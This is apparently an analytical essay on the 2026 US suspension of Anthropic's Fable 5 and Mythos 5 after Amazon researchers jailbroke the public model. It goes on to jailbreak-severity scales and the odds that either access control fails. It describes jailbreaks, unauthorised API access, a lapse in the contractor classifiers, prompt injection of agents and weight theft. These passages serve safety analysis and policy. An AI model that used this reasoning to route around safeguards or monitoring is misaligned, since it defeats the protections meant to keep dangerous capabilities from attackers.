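Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were meanwhile testing Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of what followed. The researchers found a jailbreak, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, stressing that the cyber capabilities of every leading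 model worried him. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

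The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected to the ban because it was hampering legitimate defensive research.

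In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to US organisations the government had approved.

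Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News reports that his letter cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how to release future ones. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days offline, with a classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't apply to other jailbreaks.

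### What leaked, according to each side

Anthropic's main argument is that the bypass gave nobody a new capability. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. All eight models that Anthropic listed for the exploit test, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

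Anthropic's description of the finding changed somewhat. On 12 June it wrote of "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention an exploit demonstration. It said then that it had only verbal evidence from the government and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit demonstration in its 30 June account. The addition matters because Anthropic's July scheme puts exploit development in a tier that Fable 5 should block. The company could still call the jailbreak minor, but only because weaker models could do the same work.

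Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, supported Anthropic after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI. Her view carries weight because she had read the report, though Anthropic chose to show it to her.

Amazon has revealed little. It told reporters that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. In that statement, Amazon didn't confirm the jailbreak or say how serious it thought it was. It later helped Anthropic draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, so the two companies at least agreed that the industry needed one.

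The government gave several explanations, and none included technical evidence. Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In calls with Anthropic, officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but easy to resolve.

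According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the department. He also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

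Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the safeguards both before and after the June change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Poireault also attributes this verdict to Anthropic, so the evidence is second-hand and comes from the company that benefits from it. Anthropic gives no figures from CAISI's tests and doesn't say when CAISI examined the original safeguards. If the account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, which makes it harder to see what technical assessment the order was based on.

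The government may have been worried about more than this jailbreak. Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied on a power to place interim controls on technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence might obtain. Neither legal ground requires a safeguard to have failed. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost some trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. Concern about who could obtain the model would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users did not need a jailbreak.

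These grounds also had legal problems. The Commerce Department had previously advised that using software through the cloud is not an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground."

Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrower question of what leaked. It says Amazon's method exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models and gave access only to routine defensive work, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. Weaker models nearly match Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws but fall far behind it at turning flaws into complete exploits. A jailbreak tested only on easy flaws would therefore produce results that weaker models could match, even if it also unlocked the harder work. A better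 test would apply Amazon's method to tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do.

The government had a reasonable case for wanting that test, and a pause while someone ran it would have been easier to defend than an open-ended licence requirement without stated reasons. Anthropic's objection to the precedent also has merit. If every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could keep a model on the market, because all current safeguards are vulnerable to such jailbreaks. But a developer whose model is more dangerous than its rivals' should expect officials to take even a small failure more seriously. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos.

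The repair is somewhat inconsistent with Anthropic's argument. If even Haiku 4.5 can produce the demonstration, blocking it on Fable 5 barely hinders attackers, while the new classifier interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often. The classifier may have prevented something worse, but on Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, it did more to settle the dispute than to reduce the risk.

### Four measures of severity

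On 30 June, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four measures: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The first two describe what an attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in early July.

| Measure | What scores high | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
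| Capability gain | Expert-level help that existing tools can't provide | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or tasks | Above zero, since it worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone with little skill at prompting can turn it into an attack | Unclear, because the public accounts describe no attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Researchers found it within two days but reported it privately |

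Anthropic says the four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it.

Assessors score capability gain first, and if that score is zero, they stop and rate the finding CJS-0. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would get that rating, however broad or easy to use the technique was. Anthropic drafted this rule after the suspension, and the rule settles the dispute in Anthropic's favour. It is still sensible, since a technique that gives attackers only what they already have does little damage. But the score depends on whether assessors look only at the results in a report or also investigate what else the technique could produce. If Amazon's method had worked on tasks that weaker models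 can't do, the capability score would have been higher and the other three measures would have counted.

The discoverability measure is also hard to apply here. The draft gives the top score to a technique so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's finding arguably fits both descriptions, since confidentiality protects little if other people can find the same technique in two days.

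Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This baseline follows from the idea of uplift, but it also means the least careful developers can lower the scores of jailbreaks on everyone's models. If attackers can easily jailbreak a rival model that is nearly as capable, jailbreaking Fable adds less to what they can already do.

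### The framework by December 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since taken up Anthropic's idea. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which uses almost the same four measures, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up a severity score, ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up a likelihood score, and the two combine into a rating from low to critical.

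The Forum's framework kept the moving baseline and still gives capability gain the decisive role. The top score for gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. A jailbreak must work in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign to get the top score for scope. The Forum adds that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still need attention under a company's ordinary policies and security procedures. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

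The Forum is accepting comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its ratings before then. Both the framework and Anthropic's draft cover only cyber jailbreaks, so a developer that learned of a biology jailbreak would still have no common scale for rating it.

Anthropic has also opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, which may discourage the specialists whose work takes longest. AI Frontiers welcomed the terms but wanted a similar channel for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks.

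A rating from the companies would not bind the government. Anthropic has promised US agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, so officials should have more information next time. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process in a presidential order of 2 June. Under that process, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release.

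## Must both layers hold? The argument premise by premise

In June 2026 the US government closed both versions of the model after researchers bypassed the safeguards on only one. Whether a failure in one version affects the other depends on how their controls interact.

### Barriers in a row and separate entrances

Barriers stand in a row when an attacker must pass all of them. A burglar who has to climb a fence, force a door and open a safe gets nothing without doing all three, so even a weak barrier adds some protection. But if a room has separate entrances, the burglar needs only one of them, so adding a second entrance can't make the room safer, however good its lock is.

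Each version has several safeguards that an attacker must get past in turn. Anthropic calls this approach "defense in depth" and accepts that none of Fable 5's safety mechanisms is perfect alone. To misuse Fable, an attacker must get a request past the classifiers, get the model to comply despite its refusal training, and finish before Anthropic notices and closes the account. To misuse Mythos, an attacker must pass the vetting or take over an approved account, get past any safeguards the tier leaves in place, and avoid detection.

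OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the same argument. If one layer fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert the company. The post is mostly about keeping OpenAI's own models under control, but the argument also applies when the threat is a human user.

An attacker can either jailbreak Fable, which requires no vetting, or use a stolen Mythos account, which requires no jailbreak. Even if each version has many layers of protection, those in one version don't help when the other's fail.

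### The argument

No published analysis appears to set out the implications for a two-version release. The argument below, the calculations and most of the objections that follow are reconstructions.

1. Both versions carry the same dangerous capability.
2. An attacker may choose whichever version is easier to misuse.
3. Nothing further stands behind either version's control.

It follows that the capability is protected only if both controls hold.

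*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", comes closest to making this argument. It compares developers rather than versions of one model, and an attacker can pick whichever developer's model is easiest to break. The reasoning is stronger for two versions of one model. A rival's model may not be able to do what Fable can, but an attacker who gets into Mythos has the same underlying model as Fable.

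Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* made a related point about the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April, arguing that measured rollouts "don't work if the perimeter isn't actually secure." No public version existed then, so the remark concerns only restricted access.

### What the chances add up to

Suppose that a determined attacker has a 10% chance of getting the dangerous capability through the public version (*p* = 0.10) and a 5% chance through the restricted version (*q* = 0.05). Both numbers are invented. If the two controls fail independently, the chance that both stop the attacker is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the chance that at least one fails is:

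1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145

If the attacker had to pass both controls in a row, the chance of success would be *p* × *q*, or 0.005. An attacker who can try each control separately, and needs to get past only one, is 29 times more likely to succeed.

A perfect classifier would reduce *p* to zero and the total from 0.145 to 0.05. That is a large improvement, so good classifiers are worth having even when the vetting is imperfect. But better classifiers alone cannot reduce the total below 0.05.

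The formula also affects where a developer should spend its effort. With barriers in a row, halving either chance halves the total. With separate entrances, halving *p* reduces the total to 0.0975, while halving *q* reduces it only to 0.1225. Improving the stronger control reduces the total less, and doesn't reduce it at all if the other entrance is wide open.

The difference is larger with several attackers. If ten such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79% if the layers are separate entrances and 5% if they are barriers in a row.

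Published tests don't supply real values for *p* or *q*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of breaking a model's safeguards within one attempt. For jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in its November results. But *p* covers everything one attacker does before giving up or losing the account. If attempts were independent, eight of them would raise 1.4% to more than 10%.

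The value of *q* is even harder to estimate, because there seems to be no comparable public test of vetting. A developer could run one by paying testers to apply with false credentials or to try to borrow a partner's account.

### When a control or a version is missing

People who ask whether the design works with only one layer may mean different situations, and the formula gives very different results for them.

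| What is missing | Effect | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.05 | 14.5% |
| The classifiers on the public version | *p* rises to 1 | 100% |
| The vetting for the restricted version | *q* rises to 1 | 100% |
| The restricted version itself | Only *p* remains | 10% |
| The public version itself | Only *q* remains | 5% |

Vetting and classifiers are each pointless without the other. If the public version had no classifiers, an attacker could use it and never apply for access, and if applicants weren't vetted, an attacker could ask for the version without classifiers. The two figures of 100% are slightly too high, since the model's refusal training would still stop some requests, though how many varies between models. In their developers' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost no advanced security requests even with the screening off, while Opus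 5.5 completed most of its trials under Red Team Access.

Removing the restricted version gives the attacker one fewer way in, which on these numbers lowers the attacker's chance from 14.5% to 10%. But the table leaves out what defenders lose. Jacobs writes in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that by June, organisations with Mythos Preview had reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Without a restricted version, they would have had to look for those flaws with weaker tools, and some would probably have stayed open to attackers.

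Removing the restricted version may also increase *p*. Defenders and biologists who couldn't get an exemption could get better service only by pressing the developer to loosen the public classifiers. With the invented numbers, removing the restricted version stops being worthwhile if this pressure raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.145.

Biology is a partial test of the argument. For most of the first two months after the June launch, biologists had little or no access to a restricted version, and users complained loudly about the blocks. Anthropic then retrained the classifier to block far fewer biology questions. This supports the idea that complaints lead to looser classifiers, but it doesn't show that protection suffered, because Anthropic mainly unblocked harmless questions and kept blocking professional research.

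A restricted version does not end the pressure either. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked far fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, even though Anthropic had by then opened its access programme to many more security teams. If the safeguards are as robust as before, as the company claims, the change helped honest users without raising *p*.

Removing the public version gives the lowest figure in the table apart from withholding the model altogether. Mythos Preview was offered this way between April and June. Everyone who wants the model for ordinary work is left with Opus instead of Fable, which makes a considerable difference on long programming tasks and a small one on many others.

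### Whether both versions carry the same capability

Anthropic has more or less stated the first premise. In Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, a spokesperson said that Fable 5 without safeguards "would be exceptionally strong at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities".

The fallback sends dangerous requests to a weaker model only when the classifiers flag them. When a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, Fable answers with its full ability, so the fallback does not refute the premise.

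Exemptions by subject weaken the premise more. Someone who stole a biologist's account to get an exploit would face the same cyber classifiers as any user of Fable, so the account would not help. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each subject. The public version is an entrance for both exploits and virology, while accounts with cyber exemptions are entrances only for exploits, and accounts with biology exemptions only for virology.

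Even within one subject, the two versions can expose different amounts of the capability when they fail. Suppose that a typical jailbreak of the public version exposes a tenth of it and that a Red Team account on the restricted version exposes all of it. With failure probabilities of 0.10 for the public version and 0.05 for the restricted one, the average share an attacker gets is 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 through the public version and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 through the restricted version. The restricted version therefore exposes five times as much on average, even though it fails half as often.

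The real shares are unknown, though the evidence points the same way. Amazon's jailbreak produced work that weaker models could also do, at least on the flaws in Amazon's report, while the safeguards never intervened in the 50 Red Team trials of Opus 5.5. Comparing the two controls only by how often they fail underrates the importance of vetting. A universal jailbreak would remove most of the difference, which is a good reason for Anthropic's focus on them.

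The premise fits OpenAI less well, because GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra at most security work.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a proposal for regulating access, treats capability as decisive. It sorts AI systems into three tiers and would open the highest only to vetted organisations. A developer couldn't move a capable system to a lower tier by declaring a harmless purpose for it. Read strictly, the scheme would put Fable in the same tier as Mythos, because a classifier changes which requests the model answers but not its capability. Toh and Jain don't discuss two-version releases, and they might reply that one should judge the whole product, classifiers included, though the strength of that reply depends on how well the classifiers work.

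### Whether attackers can choose the easier way

Many attackers could misuse only one of the two versions. A teenager who finds a working jailbreak on a forum probably doesn't know anyone at a partner organisation. A contractor's friend may be able to borrow access but lack the skill to jailbreak a model. The April group was closer to the contractor's friend. According to Tech Brew, it guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming conventions and needed no sophisticated exploit. The Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable's safeguards in June used skilful prompting and didn't need access to Mythos.

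Since attackers differ in this way, closing one route stops everyone who could use only that route, which is a reason for developers to improve either control whenever they can. But two versions also expose the capability to a wider range of people than one would, because each is open to a different kind of attacker.

Well-funded attackers come closest to having the choice the premise describes. An intelligence service can hire specialists to look for jailbreaks while also recruiting an employee at a partner organisation. If these methods had a 50% and a 40% chance of success, the service would have a 70% chance of succeeding with at least one. An amateur with chances of 1% and 0.1% would have about a 1.1% chance. Both controls may therefore hold against amateurs but fail against a state, and a single average for all attackers would hide this difference.

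Skilled criminals fall somewhere in between, and better classifiers may change their behaviour. If jailbreaking Fable becomes harder, a stolen Mythos login becomes more valuable, and more people will try to steal one. So *q* can rise when *p* falls, even if the vetting stays the same.

A defender of the two-version design would say that access to the two versions isn't comparable. Fable is open to the public, so Anthropic knows little about most of its users, but it has vetted the organisations that can prompt Mythos. Few people can misuse Mythos, and Anthropic can watch them closely.

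An attacker needs to get in through only one organisation, so the small number with access is less reassuring than it sounds. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos after Project Glasswing expanded in June. If an attacker had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in through each one, the chance of getting in through at least one would be about 18%. To keep *q* at 0.05, the chance for each organisation would have to be below roughly 1 in 3,900. David Lindner similarly warned that every additional partner made a leak more likely.

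Newer products add more entrances. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, even if they aren't in the Cyber Verification Program. These customers can't prompt the model, so an attacker would gain much less. If an attacker still had a 1% chance of getting the capability this way, the total would rise from 0.145 to about 0.154.

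Monitoring the restricted version is also less effective than one might expect, because a request for a working exploit stands out in Fable's traffic but is ordinary among the penetration testers who use Mythos. Knowing who the users are instead helps with deterrence and investigation. A customer who has given a real name and signed a contract has something to lose, and investigators know where to start. That deters dishonest customers more than it deters a thief who uses someone else's name.

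### Whether anything stands behind the two controls

The third premise is the weakest, because the developer can still monitor use of both versions, close accounts and repair safeguards that have failed. Help Net Security notes that the safeguards on both 5.2 models check for patterns of misuse across multiple requests. In June, Anthropic announced a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

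Toh and Jain concede that tiered access "does not eliminate misuse". They base their case for it on the developer's ability to restrict, correct or withdraw the model after release.

Monitoring covers both versions, so an attacker who gets past either control must still evade it. Suppose it stops half of these attackers before they obtain anything useful. Then *p* falls to 0.05, *q* falls to 0.025, and the total falls from 0.145 to about 0.074. Halving *p* alone would reduce the total only to 0.0975. A measure that covers both versions is therefore worth more than an equally effective measure on one of them, and a developer who has to choose should generally prefer it.

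But most of these measures work only after the model has answered, so their value depends on how long the misuse takes. An amateur weapon-maker who needs answers for weeks gives the monitors time to notice. A cyberattack may take much less time. Jacobs notes that Fable and Mythos can work unattended for longer than earlier Claude models, so an attacker might set a task in the evening and have the result before anyone has reviewed the first alert. The premise is close to true for short cyber tasks and clearly false for long biological projects.

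The premise is also closer to true for customers with zero data retention, because the developer has no stored records to search for patterns.

Barriers outside the developer's control also limit the harm either version can do. An exploit usually fails against software that its owner has already patched, and written instructions don't supply a laboratory or the practice needed to use one. These barriers make any single failure less likely to end in disaster. But the developer restricts the model because it helps people overcome them, so it would be circular to count them in full as a reason why the restrictions needn't hold.

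### Failures with a common cause

The calculation so far assumed that the two controls fail independently. They may not, since one company runs both, often with the same staff and monitoring systems.

If *b* is the chance that both controls fail, the chance that at least one fails is *p* + *q* − *b*. With the invented numbers, this chance ranges from 0.10, if vetting fails only when the classifiers do, to 0.15, if the two never fail together. If the failures are independent, it is 0.145, near the top of that range. So for separate entrances, a shared cause of failure makes little difference to the chance that at least one control fails, and can lower it slightly, provided that *p* and *q* stay the same.

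Dependence matters much more for barriers in a row. The chance of passing both is *b*, which is 0.005 if they are independent but can rise to 0.05 if the same trick defeats both. The attacker is then ten times more likely to succeed, and the weaker barrier adds no protection. Defence in depth within Fable therefore depends on its layers having different weaknesses. Anthropic's researchers found some evidence for this in their two-stage design, where the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. Refusal training and the classifiers may be less independent, because disguising the purpose of a request could defeat both.

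A failure in one version can also cause a failure in the other, which does raise the total. Someone with improper access to Mythos could use it to develop jailbreaks for Fable and then publish them. The failure of vetting would then benefit thousands of people who could never have obtained a Mythos account. Conversely, an attacker could use a jailbroken Fable to break into a partner organisation and steal its credentials. No public report describes either case, but both involve the kind of work that Anthropic says the model does well.

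In June, access to both versions also depended on the public version's safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* traces the restrictions on both to Amazon's bypass of Fable's safeguards. A security team that used only Mythos lost access partly because of a weakness in a product it didn't use. An attacker needs only one control to fail, and this one failure was also enough to shut out honest users of both versions. Organisations that rely on the restricted version should plan for losing access when the public version's safeguards fail.

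### What it means for a control to hold

If a control holds only when it never fails, the argument leads to too strong a conclusion, that a developer must withhold every dangerous model from everyone. No current classifier meets that standard, and no vetting programme with thousands of users could. Anthropic sets itself a lower standard, that the remaining universal jailbreaks be "sufficiently slow and costly" for it to stop them in time.

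On that standard, *p* describes a race between the attacker and the developer. Suppose an attacker finds working jailbreaks at an average rate of 0.1 per week, and the developer detects and removes such attackers at an average rate of 0.9 per week. If both rates are constant, the attacker's chance of winning is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.10. Doubling the speed of detection reduces this to about 0.053 without improving the classifiers.

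Cost is a less dependable obstacle than detection. FAR.AI's unsuccessful search on Fable 5 cost $14,200, which would discourage a hobbyist, but even a much larger sum would hardly deter a ransomware gang that expects to collect millions. A control that is expensive to defeat stops attackers who value success less than the effort it takes, but Anthropic expects some attackers to value it highly.

The definition should also include severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the Frontier Model Forum's draft framework, which rates jailbreaks by degree. A developer using it can say that a control has failed slightly, instead of only that it held or failed. No such scale exists for vetting failures. It would need to record how many people got in, what their accounts could do and how long they kept access.

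The control on Mythos Preview failed in April by almost any definition, since the group got in immediately, apparently with little effort, and kept its access for two weeks. Tech Brew relays Bloomberg's report that the members were "building simple websites" with the model. No harm resulted because of the project they chose, and none of the known controls had forced that choice. Other groups could also have got in and learned something dangerous, as the article warns, but nobody has produced evidence that any did.

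The April case supports the part of the argument about vetting. It shows that a restricted version can fail without any jailbreak, and that better classifiers on a public version would have made no difference.

The June jailbreak is harder to judge. Skilled researchers needed no more than two days to find a technique that got past Fable's safeguards. But if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak was minor, the safeguards failed on some requests and still held for the capability they were meant to protect. That remains uncertain until someone tests the technique on harder tasks. Strict vetting of Mythos users couldn't have prevented the bypass, because the researchers used the public version.

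Neither case helps much in estimating *p* or *q*. Both became known because the people involved reported what they had done or talked about it. A criminal who found a way into either version would have good reason to keep quiet, so there have probably been more failures than we know about.

The argument gives little support for closing Mythos, the restricted version, because of a jailbreak in Fable. The jailbreak did not make Mythos easier to access, and closing Mythos took a tool away from defenders. Officials also worried about who was on Mythos's list of approved users, but they could address that by checking the list. In late June they let Mythos return first, to US organisations they had approved.

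## What neither layer covers, and designs that remove the capability instead

Vetting and classifiers protect the underlying model only when people use it through the developer's service. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads a similar model from another company, bypasses both. Both controls are also designed to catch harmful users, so they may miss harm that a model causes without being asked. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that lack the dangerous capability.

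### Theft of the weights

A stolen copy of the weights would still have the model's refusal training, but this training is cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older model with published weights, for less than $200 of computing.

Anthropic wrote in its June system card that a "highly sophisticated and well-resourced state threat actor" that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritising this, or that the risk was higher than for other models already on the market.

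The comparison with other models is only partly reassuring, because all of them may be easy for a state to steal. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, liked that the company's August report considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk they add to what everyone else's models already make possible. Anthropic's June comparison concerns marginal risk, while its "significant chance" refers to absolute risk.

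Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company's security might not stop a state. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report on ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its ASL-3 measures to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown flaws into one attack. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop attackers of that kind.

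Anthropic lists ten controls on the weights. For example, two people must approve any access, and a cap on outgoing data slows anyone trying to copy a file as large as the weights. The public edition redacts caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which, so outsiders can't judge how strong the controls are.

Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Theft becomes more attractive to states as tighter customer checks and other safeguards make the two versions harder to misuse.

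In the earlier invented example, an intelligence service had a 70% chance of misusing at least one of the two versions. Adding an independent 20% chance of stealing the weights would raise its overall chance of misuse to 76%. If Anthropic then made both controls perfect, the service would still have a 20% chance through theft. An amateur's chance of stealing the weights is close to zero, so the two controls matter much more against amateurs.

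### Access through contractors and hijacked agents

Some people, such as contractors who rate answers for training, use a developer's models without being customers of either version. The Risk Report describes two failures that involved these contractors.

The first appears to be the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April, since the dates and the vendor connection match. ai.rud.is reports that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. The key worked for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about the unauthorised use, and says nobody reached the weights or customer data.

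The second failure lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, all traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the classifiers that block biological weapons questions. About 50,000 people, whom only the vendors had vetted, exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later used a newer model to check the transcripts it had kept. The model flagged 62 transcripts that were not from red-teaming, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

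That result makes a serious incident unlikely, and the gap closed before Anthropic released Mythos 5. But Anthropic used its own model to review its own failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so.

An attacker might also hijack an approved customer's AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a bioweapon this way. It argues that criminals could already profit from hijacking agents to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and nobody is known to have done so at scale. This is decent evidence that no easy, general method exists, but weaker evidence about a spy who needs to hijack one particular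 agent and will spend whatever time and money it takes.

### Comparable models from other developers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it without the developer's knowledge. If such a model can do what Mythos can, restricting Mythos no longer keeps the capability from attackers.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) provides the main estimate of how soon that might happen in cybersecurity. AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, including one that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack successfully.

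| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The range describes the best open-weight result on each kind of test, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. A long network run cost less with the open models,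 at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

AISI warns that these results don't predict how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps it has measured. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping. Moonshot had planned to publish K3's weights at the end of July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Given a lag of 4 to 7 months, K3's shortfall is expected and doesn't show that the lag is growing.

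According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a newer open model, is already as capable as Mythos 5, though this is an opinion given without test results. If it is right, keeping Mythos 5 from attackers would do almost nothing for cybersecurity.

Evidence outside cybersecurity is thinner. An older estimate in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on other organisations' data, puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. When Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks, they typically scored between its Sonnet and Mythos-class models and often still showed concerning capabilities. Neither finding shows how far open models lag behind closed ones in the virology and toxicology that Fable blocks.

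With a lag this short, the two-version design mainly delays attackers. By the midpoints of AISI's two ranges, the delay has shrunk by nearly a third, from about 8 months to 5.5. How useful the delay is depends on what defenders do with it. A software flaw that a Mythos user finds and fixes in those months stays fixed when attackers get a similar model. Quick fixes are rarer in biology, because new vaccines and treatments usually take longer to develop than a software patch.

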